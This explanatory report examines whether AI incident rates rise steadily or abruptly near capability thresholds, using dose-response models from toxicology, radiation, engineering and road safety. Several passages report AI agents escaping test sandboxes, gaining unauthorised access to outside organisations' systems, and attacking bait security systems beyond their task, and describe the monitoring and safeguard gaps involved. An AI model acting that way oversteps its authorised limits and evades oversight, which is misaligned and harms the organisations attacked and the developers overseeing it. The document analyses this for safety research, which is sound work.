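# How AI incident rates change as safety margins shrink and capability thresholds approach

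## Incidents, exposure, safety margins and capability thresholds

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user and an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) breaking into a company's servers during a test. Developers, regulators and researchers want to know how often incidents will happen as AI systems become more capable and more people use them, and in particular whether incidents become more frequent in a predictable way as a system nears some limit. Several older safety fields have fitted curves that relate the rate of harm to closeness to a limit.

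Suppose an AI system moves halfway from its present state to a dangerous limit. Its incident rate might rise a little, double, or stay flat and jump only when the system crosses the limit. If the rate rises steadily, today's minor failures carry information about the serious ones to come. If it stays flat and then jumps, a system could have a clean record and still be one model release away from trouble. Distinguishing these cases requires incident rates, but the public record consists mostly of counts.

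### From counts to rates

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents mixes together how much people use AI systems, how often the systems cause harm per use, and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. Epidemiologists face much the same problem when a disease spreads through a population of unknown size and doctors report it unevenly.

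Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or agent tasks run. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that enter a given dataset. Their product is the count that the dataset should show:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting rate

This identity follows from the definitions and involves no theory about AI. An invented example shows why it is worth stating. A company's agents carried out one million tasks in one year and four million in the next.

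| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (agent tasks) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | × 4 |
| Incident rate (per million tasks) | 100 | 40 | × 0.4 |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 160 | × 1.6 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 12.5% | × 1.25 |
| Expected recorded incidents | 10 | 20 | × 2 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that incidents had doubled, even though each task had become 60% less likely to go wrong. An analyst who knew the exposure but assumed constant reporting would find a fall from 10 to 5 recorded incidents per million tasks, which understates the decline. If the reporting rate had instead jumped to 30% in the second year, perhaps because journalists had taken an interest, the dataset would have shown 48 incidents, or 12 per million tasks. The same analyst would then have reported a 20% increase in the incident rate, when it had actually fallen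 by 60%.

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods because a reporting bias cancels out of the comparison if it stays constant, though not if it changes. They would classify the invented company as "mitigating", since its exposure grows while harm per unit of exposure falls. They use "escalating" only when harm per unit of exposure rises and exposure does not shrink.

Small incident counts vary a good deal by chance alone. If incidents occur independently and the expected count is 10 a year, a year with 4 or 17 recorded incidents would be unremarkable.

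Definitions of incidents and exposure also differ. The OECD's monitor counts hazards (potential dangers) along with incidents. California's law on frontier AI, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events at a handful of developers. For exposure, they recommend naming the relevant uses precisely. In their example of chatbots and self-harm, exposure is the set of US conversations in which users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Conversations about recipes do not belong in the denominator, because that harm had no opportunity to occur in them.

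*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in July 2026. In six of them, Claude had reached the open internet from an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but the six runs made up three incidents, so counting incidents gives about one per 47,000 runs. The total may also be the wrong denominator, because a misconfiguration had left internet access switched on in the test environment, and runs without such access could not have produced this harm. If many of the 141,006 runs lacked it, the rate among exposed runs is higher, but the published total is not enough to calculate how much higher.

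### Ability, safeguards and volume

A safety margin is the distance between a system's current state and the point where it fails or its safeguards stop working. An engineer can state a crane's margin in tonnes, but AI safety margins have no common unit. When people say an AI system is "nearing a limit", they may mean a level of ability, the capacity of its safeguards, or a volume of use.

Most discussion of dangerous AI is about what models are able to do. One model may be able to find a weakness in a web server with an expert's guidance, and a later model may do so alone. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator expects serious new risk and requires stronger safeguards. Developers test models to judge how close they are to a threshold, but the tests tend to underestimate ability, so a model can be closer than its score suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness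 Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks, treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, because users keep finding better tools and methods for drawing out its abilities.

The capacity of safeguards and oversight is separate from the capability of models. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, software that monitors its actions, sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and the staff who respond to alarms. All of these use resources and can run out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface something concerning. If the staff on call cannot establish within another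 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. An agent that does its damage in ten minutes, or more alerts than the staff can handle, would exceed that capacity even if no model had become more capable.

In the incidents of summer 2026, this margin shrank both because safeguards weakened and because models became more capable. IST found that the cases it examined at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute shared three conditions: some safety classifiers (programs that detect misuse) were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and some path to the internet existed. The safeguards had weakened in all these cases, and in the OpenAI case the models had also become more capable. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandbox weakness was old, but earlier models had run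 into the same obstacle and given up, so the barrier had been adequate until their successors arrived.

A more capable model need not have a smaller safety margin. OpenAI's Astra is better at finding and exploiting security flaws than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time on a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Whether the margin grew or shrank depends on how much the extra ability matters compared with the extra refusals, and the two are not measured on the same scale. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company makes this kind of comparison in its reviews, asking at each stage of development whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it has.

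Greater use can lead to more incidents even if the incident rate stays the same. If each use independently carries the same small chance r of an incident, the chance of at least one incident in N uses is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At the rate of one in 23,500 from Anthropic's review, a developer would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one affected run in 1,000 runs, about 35% in 10,000 and nearly 99% in 100,000. The real runs were probably not independent, since a shared misconfiguration caused the incidents, and such clustering makes long periods without incidents more likely than the formula implies. Even so, a developer may go years without an incident, increase its use tenfold and then see several in a month, with the same model and safeguards throughout.

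IST ends by asking whether similar incidents at two leading developers mean that both have crossed "a shared capability threshold", and leaves the question open. The facts it lists fit that explanation, but they would also fit if both developers habitually tested with safeguards off, or if the number of test runs had grown enough for rare events to appear. Only the threshold explanation would make the incidents evidence about a level of ability.

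### How developers set capability thresholds

OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds for "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's staff write a threat model, an account of how a capable AI system could lead to severe harm, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. They derive two thresholds from each threat model. An AI model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. It reaches "Critical" when it poses a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards even during development.

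In cybersecurity, a model meets the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. These criteria describe what a model can do and don't specify a number of incidents per task or per year. A Critical threshold for AI research does include a number, since a model meets it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But that number measures the speed of progress, and what harm might follow from that speed is open to argument.

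Test results inform OpenAI's decision about whether a model has reached a capability level, but they don't settle it. OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and may ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. The determination reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leadership can accept or reject the committee's recommendations.

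OpenAI mostly could not have set its threshold at the level of capability where harm began to rise. Under its own criteria, it tracks an area only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools available before frontier AI. Such a harm has no historical record that could show where a rise began. OpenAI accepts this and notes that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

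OpenAI responded to the possibility that its model Astra had reached a capability threshold before confirming that it had. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security at once and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

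Misbehaviour also did not jump when a model crossed the Critical threshold, at least in the comparisons that OpenAI published with that announcement. One comparison used the hardest tasks from a hacking test and added surrounding security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, attacked those systems in 56% of tests. Astra, rated Critical, never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get round the block. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to stay within its authorised scope, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of greater capability alone. They do show that a model with a higher capability rating can behave better than one with a lower rating. The rating concerns what a model could do, while the incident rate also depends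 on what it tends to do and what restrains it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, in an amendment to its S-1 (the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public). According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A researcher who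 plots the date on which Anthropic "crossed" its threshold would therefore be plotting a forecast.

Setting thresholds this way makes sense because, for harms on this scale, a company that waited for the incident rate to change before strengthening its safeguards would act too late. However, it also makes the thresholds harder to use as data later.

### Dose-response curves

Other fields use a dose-response curve to describe how harm changes as a system nears a limit. The curve gives the probability or rate of harm at each level of a cause, called the dose. In a linear no-threshold model, harm rises in proportion to dose from zero. In a threshold model, harm stays at its background level up to some dose and rises beyond it. For AI, the dose might be a model's score on a test of hacking ability, or the share of its safeguards' capacity that it uses up. Under the linear model, a system halfway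 to the limit would add half of the increase in harm expected at the limit. Under a threshold model with its threshold at the limit, it would add none.

Researchers estimate a dose-response threshold from data on harm, whereas a company chooses a capability threshold beforehand to decide when to act. The two could coincide, but the way companies choose capability thresholds does not ensure this, and the policies themselves make it harder to check. OpenAI strengthened Astra's training, monitoring and containment because the model was approaching the Critical level. If those measures work, the incident rate may fall at exactly the point where researchers would expect a rise under a dose-response threshold.

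## Curves that other safety fields use near a limit

Toxicologists can measure a dose-response curve more directly than most safety researchers because they choose the dose. In a typical experiment, they give groups of animals different doses of a chemical, count how many in each group fall ill, and fit a curve to the fractions. Radiation epidemiologists, structural engineers and road-safety researchers have less control over the dose, but much of the toxicologist's reasoning also applies to their work.

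### Tolerances and population curves in toxicology

Suppose that each animal has a tolerance, T. At any lower dose it stays healthy, and at T or above it falls ill. The fraction of a population that falls ill at dose d is then the fraction whose tolerance is d or less:

P(d) = Pr(T ≤ d)

If every animal had a tolerance of exactly 100 mg, this curve would be a step from 0 to 1 at 100 mg. Real animals differ in weight, age and metabolism, so their tolerances spread out. Toxicologists often assume that the logarithm of tolerance follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives the log-probit curve:

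P(d) = Φ((ln d − μ) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The median tolerance is e^μ, and a larger σ makes the curve shallower. If the logarithm of tolerance follows a logistic distribution with scale s instead, the result is the log-logistic curve:

P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln d − μ) / s))

The table below applies both curves to an invented population with a median tolerance of 100 mg. It uses σ = 0.5 and s = 0.276, which gives the two distributions the same standard deviation.

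| Dose (mg) | Ill, log-probit | Ill, log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002% | 0.024% |
| 25 | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 91.7% | 92.5% |

The population curve is smooth even though every animal in this population has a sharp threshold, so a smooth curve can't show that individuals lack thresholds. The curve would look the same if no animal had a fixed tolerance and each had an 8.3% chance of falling ill at 50 mg. A toxicologist could tell the two cases apart by giving the same animals the same dose again. The same animals would fall ill both times if tolerances were fixed, but mostly different ones would if illness were pure chance. This test is impossible when the dose kills the animals or permanently harms them.

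The two curves stay within three percentage points of each other between 50 and 200 mg, where an experiment of ordinary size would produce some sick animals. At 10 mg they differ by a factor of more than 100. No affordable experiment could show which is right at that dose, because even on the higher curve only about one animal in 4,000 would get sick.

If a fraction g of animals falls ill without any dose, toxicologists add g as a third parameter and write g + (1 − g)P(d). Simpler probit and logistic curves use the dose instead of its logarithm. *Dichotomous Models*, a set of slides by Davis, Gift and Zhao of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), classifies these simpler curves as linear at low doses and the logarithmic versions as nonlinear there. An analyst who picks a curve therefore makes an assumption about low doses, where there is the least data.

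Toxicologists also call the threshold model a hockey-stick model, after the shape of its graph. Its formula is:

P(d) = g when d ≤ τ
P(d) = g + b(d − τ) when d > τ

The parameters are the background g, the threshold τ and the slope b. Small experiments can make a curve with no threshold look like a hockey stick. In the invented population, a group of 50 animals given 25 mg would have no sick animals about 87% of the time, while a group of 50 given 50 mg would have about four. An analyst could easily fit a threshold between the two doses. Zero cases among 50 animals are compatible with a true risk of almost 6%.

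Regulators mostly avoid the problem by estimating a different quantity. The benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose that produces a small, specified increase in risk, called the benchmark response (BMR). For yes-or-no outcomes, a common definition is:

[P(BMD) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)] = BMR

EPA's *Benchmark Dose (BMD) Methods* generally sets the specified risk, or benchmark response, between 1% and 10%. That range works because different curves give similar doses within it. In the invented population, the log-probit and log-logistic curves give benchmark doses of 53 and 55 mg at a 10% response, and 31 and 28 mg at 1%. At one in a million, they give 9.3 and 2.2 mg, so the dose depends mainly on which curve the analyst chose.

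The older practice was to look for the highest tested dose with no observed effect. This rewarded weak experiments, because a study with fewer animals is more likely to miss an effect. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) now recommends a Bayesian version of the benchmark dose. Its *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022) treats the lower bound on the benchmark dose as a potential starting point for setting safe levels, and the ratio of the upper to the lower bound as the measure of uncertainty. Using fewer animals moves the bounds apart, so a weak experiment leads to a stricter limit.

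Analysts still disagree about which curves to include and how to compute the bounds. For cancer data, one EPA programme uses the multistage model as a matter of policy:

P(d) = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp(−β₁d − β₂d² − …))

This curve is linear at low doses whenever β₁ is above zero. According to Davis and colleagues, the programme chose it because it fits most cancer experiments and keeps assessments consistent. When neither biology nor policy favours a model, assessors usually choose the one that fits the data best. Aerts et al. (2026), in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, re-analysed a small and poorly designed experiment. A standard resampling method gave confidence intervals that changed a lot with the number of resamples, while their Bayesian estimates stayed stable. Including information from several earlier studies improved the estimates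 further, but this is possible only for chemicals that have already been studied.

### Radiation and the linear no-threshold model

Toxicologists can confine themselves to risks of 1% or more, but radiation regulators have to consider smaller ones because most people who work near reactors or X-ray machines receive doses far below those at which anyone has clearly measured harm.

Some radiation injuries have thresholds. Skin damage doesn't occur below a certain dose, so a regulator can set a limit some distance below that dose. But estimates of these thresholds can change. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) puts the threshold for damage to the lens of the eye at about 0.5 gray (Gy, a unit of absorbed radiation energy), but there is growing evidence that cataracts begin at lower doses or have no threshold.

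The long dispute is about cancer. For a cumulative dose Z, the linear no-threshold model gives a cancer death rate of:

rate = baseline × (1 + βZ)

A threshold model has one more parameter, the threshold τ:

rate = baseline when Z ≤ τ
rate = baseline × (1 + β(Z − τ)) when Z > τ

Some of the best direct evidence comes from nuclear workers, many of whom have worn radiation badges since the 1940s. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports the latest results of INWORKS, which combines records from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study followed 309,932 workers for a combined 10.7 million person-years. By the end of follow-up, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, which exclude blood cancers such as leukaemia.

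Richardson and colleagues grouped the workers by country, age, sex, year of birth and several other traits. Each group had its own baseline death rate, and all groups shared one slope β. Because cancers take years to develop, the team ignored any dose from the most recent 10 years. The estimated slope was 0.52 per gray (Gy), with a 90% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77, so a dose of 1 Gy would raise the rate of death from solid cancer by 52%. Few workers received a dose near that level. The average among those with a recorded dose was about 21 milligray (mGy), at which the fitted line gives an increase of about 1%.

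The team then repeated the analysis using only the lower part of the dose range.

| Cumulative dose range | Excess rate per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–400 mGy | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

The estimated slope rises as the dose range narrows, whereas it should shrink towards zero as the range approaches a threshold. Letting the line bend improved the fit only modestly (P = 0.11), and it bent downwards, not upwards as a threshold would produce. The interval for 0–50 mGy also excludes zero, which counts against a threshold of 50 mGy or higher. Below 20 mGy, the interval is wide enough to include no effect, the overall slope of 0.52 and a slope several times steeper, so a threshold at 10 mGy would be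 almost undetectable.

Even a much larger study would have trouble measuring the effect of low doses directly. Suppose a researcher compares workers who have received no dose with an equally large group who have each received 20 mGy. With a slope of 0.52 per Gy, the second group's rate is 1.04% higher. The researcher would need about 74,000 deaths from solid cancer in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. At 1 mGy the required number is about 30 million, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the dose. INWORKS gets a usable slope from 28,089 deaths by including workers with much higher doses, and the linear model then applies the same slope to low doses.

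A 1% effect is also small enough for ordinary biases to hide or imitate. Richardson and colleagues had no records of who smoked, so they checked for its influence indirectly. When they left out lung cancer, the slope only fell to 0.46. They also found little sign of a link between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause. Badge quality seems to matter more. The slope was 0.20 among workers hired before 1958, when badges were cruder, and 1.44 among those hired from 1965 onwards. Better measurement may not explain the whole gap, but a sevenfold difference within one study is a reason to doubt the precision of the overall slope.

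In May 2025, a presidential order told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and to consider fixed limits instead. The rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 kept the linear model as the most appropriate consensus model available. The NRC found no scientific agreement on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 millisieverts, roughly 10 mGy for the kind of radiation in INWORKS). The annual limit for workers is 5 rem. The NRC also acknowledged that at low doses the margin of error includes zero effect.

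The NRC proposed to drop the rule that facilities must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when they are already under the limits. The rule follows from the linear model, in which every reduction in dose prevents some expected harm. The NRC argues that facilities have often pursued reductions with no sensible stopping point. It would replace ALARA with a series of dose levels, each triggering stricter precautions. These levels are thresholds for action, even though the curve has no known threshold for harm in the NRC's view. AI developers use capability thresholds in a similar way. The standard dose limits would stay the same, though facilities could apply for higher public limits case by case.

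Critics accept the NRC's reading of the science but object to the policy. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Reuters that the NRC had correctly reaffirmed that no dose is safe, but that workers and the public could receive higher doses without ALARA. The Energy Department had already abandoned ALARA, and the NRC expected to finalise its own rule within months, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

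### Load and resistance in structures

An engineer who designs a beam has to allow for variation in the load as well as in the beam's strength. Call the load S and the resistance R. The beam fails when S exceeds R. If both vary independently and follow normal distributions, the difference R − S is normal too, and the probability of failure is:

P = Φ(−m / √(σ_R² + σ_S²))

Here m is the safety margin, average resistance minus average load, and σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of resistance and load. The square root is their combined standard deviation. If the load were known exactly, σ_S would be zero and the formula would become a probit curve, with the load as the dose and the beam's resistance as its tolerance.

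With both standard deviations equal to 1, the combined standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

| Margin m | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000000008 |
| 4 | 0.0023 |
| 2 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

Halving the margin from 8 to 4 raises the probability of failure about 300,000-fold. Halving it from 4 to 2 raises the probability about 34-fold, and halving it from 2 to 1 only triples it. So how much more dangerous a system becomes when it loses half its margin depends on how large the margin was compared with the variation.

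The curve has no threshold either, though it can appear to have one. Suppose corrosion reduces a beam's margin by half a unit every decade, starting from 4. The probability of failure then rises from 0.0023 to 0.0067, 0.017, 0.039 and 0.079, increasing two- to threefold each decade. An inspector with 100 such beams would probably see no failures at the first level and about eight at the last, and might well conclude that something had changed abruptly, even though the margin had shrunk at a constant rate.

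Engineers estimate the distribution of resistance by testing samples of steel or concrete until they break, and the distribution of loads from records of wind, snow and traffic. Most of those measurements lie near the middle of each distribution, but failures come from the overlap of the tails, so small errors in either distribution greatly change the calculated failure probability. If the combined standard deviation is really 2 instead of 1.41, a margin of 4 gives a failure probability of 0.023, ten times the calculated value. Replacing the normal distribution with one that fits the samples equally well can have a similar effect.

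The formula also leaves out human error. Many collapses happen because somebody misread a drawing, left out reinforcement or overlooked a load, and tests on sound steel samples don't measure how often people make these mistakes. Engineers who write building codes usually use the calculated probability to compare designs. They choose the target value partly by calculating the same probability for older structures with good records.

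### Speed and crashes

Road researchers have a large number of failures to study, which structural engineers mostly lack. They can also compare crashes before and after a country lowers a speed limit, because the road, the cars and the drivers stay almost the same.

Nilsson's 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, relates the two by a power law. If average speed changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of crashes changes from Y₀ to:

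Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁ / V₀)^α

Nilsson derived the exponents from physics and proposed an α of 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for fatal and serious crashes combined, and 2 for all injury crashes. With these values, a 10% increase in average speed would raise fatal crashes by 46% and all injury crashes by 21%.

Under this model only the percentage change matters. Ezra Hauer, another road-safety researcher, found that implausible, since cutting speed from 20 to 15 km/h would prevent the same share of fatal crashes as cutting it from 100 to 75 km/h. Very few crashes at 20 km/h kill anyone. Hauer and a colleague proposed an exponential model, in which the absolute change matters. Its simplest form is:

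Y₁ = Y₀ × exp(β(V₁ − V₀))

*A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) compared the two models using 526 estimates from 115 studies. The individual estimates were too scattered to show a pattern, so Elvik grouped them into bands by initial speed, averaged the exponent within each band and chained the results together from the fastest roads to the slowest. For injury crashes, the average exponents were all above 3 at initial speeds over 80 km/h and mostly below 2 at initial speeds of 70 km/h or less. A single exponent can't describe both ranges, which favours the exponential model.

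Both models nevertheless fitted extremely well. With bands of 5 km/h, the power model explained 95.7% of the variance in injury crashes and the exponential model explained 99.5%. These figures make both models look better than they are, because averaging removes most of the noise, as Elvik notes, and chaining puts the points in an orderly sequence that almost any smooth curve could fit. For fatal crashes, which model fitted better depended on whether Elvik weighted the data.

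*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used only studies with data from after 2000. It excluded studies of speed humps, because a hump changes the road as well as the speed. It included studies of speed cameras only if they accounted for authorities' tendency to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, because crashes usually become less frequent at such places even if nobody does anything.

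The power and exponential models again both fitted the data very well. For deaths, the power exponent was between 5.5 and 6.7, and the exponential coefficient was slightly above 0.08 per km/h. With an exponent of 5.5, a 10% increase in speed raises deaths by 69% at any starting speed. With a coefficient of 0.08, the same 10% increase raises deaths by 62% from 60 km/h and by 105% from 90 km/h. The two curves are therefore almost interchangeable on slower roads, but they lead to quite different policies on fast ones.

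The data were least reliable for the fastest roads. For initial speeds of 110 to 120 km/h, the average exponent for deaths was 16.4. Taken at face value, the estimates implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues rejected this as implausible and repeated the analysis without initial speeds above 95 km/h. Their data contained only 18 estimates for deaths in total, so a few unusual studies could dominate the top of the curve.

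### From near-collisions to crashes

Crashes at any one intersection are rare, so a city may wait years to learn whether a new layout is dangerous. Near-collisions are much more common, so road researchers film an intersection for a few hours or days, measure how close road users come to hitting each other, and use those measurements to estimate the crash rate. A common measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. This safety margin reaches zero when they crash.

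Older methods of estimating crashes from near-collisions assumed a fixed ratio between the two. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict floods higher than any on record, replaces the ratio with a curve fitted to the closest calls. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) reviews two ways of doing this. Researchers using the block-maxima approach divide a traffic recording into equal periods and keep the most dangerous moment of each. Those using the peak-over-threshold approach keep every encounter closer than a chosen cut-off.

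*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) takes the peak-over-threshold route and treats a time-to-collision of zero or less as a crash. If u is the cut-off in seconds, the probability that an encounter inside the cut-off becomes a crash is:

P(crash | near-collision) = (1 + ξu / c)^(−1/ξ)

The scale c describes how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer. The shape ξ describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down as the gap nears zero. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−u / c). If ξ is so far below zero that the bracket is zero or negative, the model gives a crash probability of zero. Multiplying the probability by the number of near-collisions in a year gives the expected number of crashes that year.

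The predicted crash rate is very sensitive to the shape parameter, ξ. Suppose a junction has 100,000 near-collisions a year, with a cut-off of 2 seconds and a scale of 0.2 seconds. The model predicts 4.5 crashes a year if ξ is zero, one crash in about ten years if ξ is −0.05, and 30 crashes a year if ξ is +0.05. With 400 recorded near-collisions, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05, so the data would barely distinguish the lowest of these forecasts from the highest.

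A longer recording would shrink that error, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the method also requires the process to behave smoothly enough for the curve to continue into a region that nobody has observed. This assumption could fail if crashes and near-collisions have different causes. For example, a driver who brakes hard with one second to spare has seen the other car, while a driver who crashes may never have looked. If most crashes happen because the driver didn't look, even careful measurement of late braking won't predict them. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) likewise keeps the probability of a conflict separate from the probability of a collision.

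In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the method against real crash records. They filmed signal-controlled intersections and measured post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there from the side. From these gaps alone, they estimated how many right-angle crashes each intersection should have. At seven of the 12 sites, the estimate fell within the confidence interval around the historical crash count. That is encouraging for a method that uses no crash records, but five misses out of 12 are more than chance variation in the crash counts can explain. The estimates were also very uncertain because the recordings were short. Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models, with unwanted outputs in place of crashes.

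### Conditions that these fits share

All of these curves depend on a measurable dose, known exposure, many comparable units, a stable outcome and a response that does not adapt to the dose.

| Field | Dose or margin | Exposure | Comparable units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | Milligrams of a chemical | Animals in each dose group | Animals of one strain | Illness |
| Radiation | Cumulative milligrays | Person-years | Workers of similar age, sex and job | Death from solid cancer |
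| Structures | Strength minus load | Years in service | Samples of one grade of steel | Collapse |
| Roads | Average speed, or time-to-collision | Traffic on the same road | Roads before and after a change | Crash |

A dose is measurable if two people who measure it get nearly the same number and if equal steps mean the same thing along the whole scale, as they do with milligrams. Poor measurement changes the fitted curve even if the true one stays the same, as may have happened with the early radiation badges. Random error in the measured dose usually flattens the fitted slope, which tends to make a hazard look milder.

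To calculate a rate at each dose, researchers need to know how many people were exposed to it. INWORKS can report a death rate for workers with low doses because it followed all of them, including the great majority who did not die of cancer. Road researchers can use crash counts alone if traffic on a road stays about the same before and after the speed limit changes. If drivers move to another road to avoid a lower limit, the count falls and researchers may attribute the drop to slower driving.

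Researchers can attribute a difference in harm to the dose when the subjects they compare are similar. Toxicologists breed similar animals and assign doses at random. Epidemiologists have to sort people into similar groups after exposure, and can do so only by recorded traits. Sample size matters as much as similarity, because a curve near a limit depends on rare events. With 18 estimates, Elvik and colleagues could not get a believable slope at the highest speeds.

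The outcome has to mean the same thing throughout the study. Death is one of the most stable outcomes, but Richardson and colleagues still chose the broad category of all solid cancers, partly because death certificates are less reliable about particular types. Police reports of minor crashes are much less stable, since the share of crashes that drivers report can change with insurance rules.

Adaptation is the hardest of the five to rule out, and it is part of the radiation dispute. Cells repair damaged DNA, and the NRC accepts that their response to low doses is complex and probably adaptive. This is one reason a straight line extrapolated from high doses may overstate the harm. Roads have changed too, and Elvik and colleagues asked whether modern cars had made speed less important. They found that the exponent for injury crashes had instead roughly doubled, from about 2 in the earlier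 analysis to about 4, although the same two formulas still fitted. Drivers, carmakers and cells all respond to danger to some extent, but slowly or weakly enough for researchers to fit a curve before the relationship changes. AI developers can respond faster, as OpenAI did with Astra.

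## Why AI failures might rise sharply, rise steadily or fall with capability

To fit a dose-response curve to AI systems, a researcher needs a number for the dose. If the limit is a level of capability, the main candidates are a combined benchmark score, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and how well the model predicts text. The choice of measure can affect whether the same harms seem to rise gently or steeply.

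### Capability measures as a dose

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158. This estimate is fairly precise, and a combined index can stay useful after any single benchmark becomes too easy. But the units have no meaning outside the index, so a rise from 150 to 160 might add much more or much less ability to cause harm than a rise from 130 to 140.

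METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete 50% of the time. METR estimates this by giving agents tasks that take humans a known time and fitting a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of that time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

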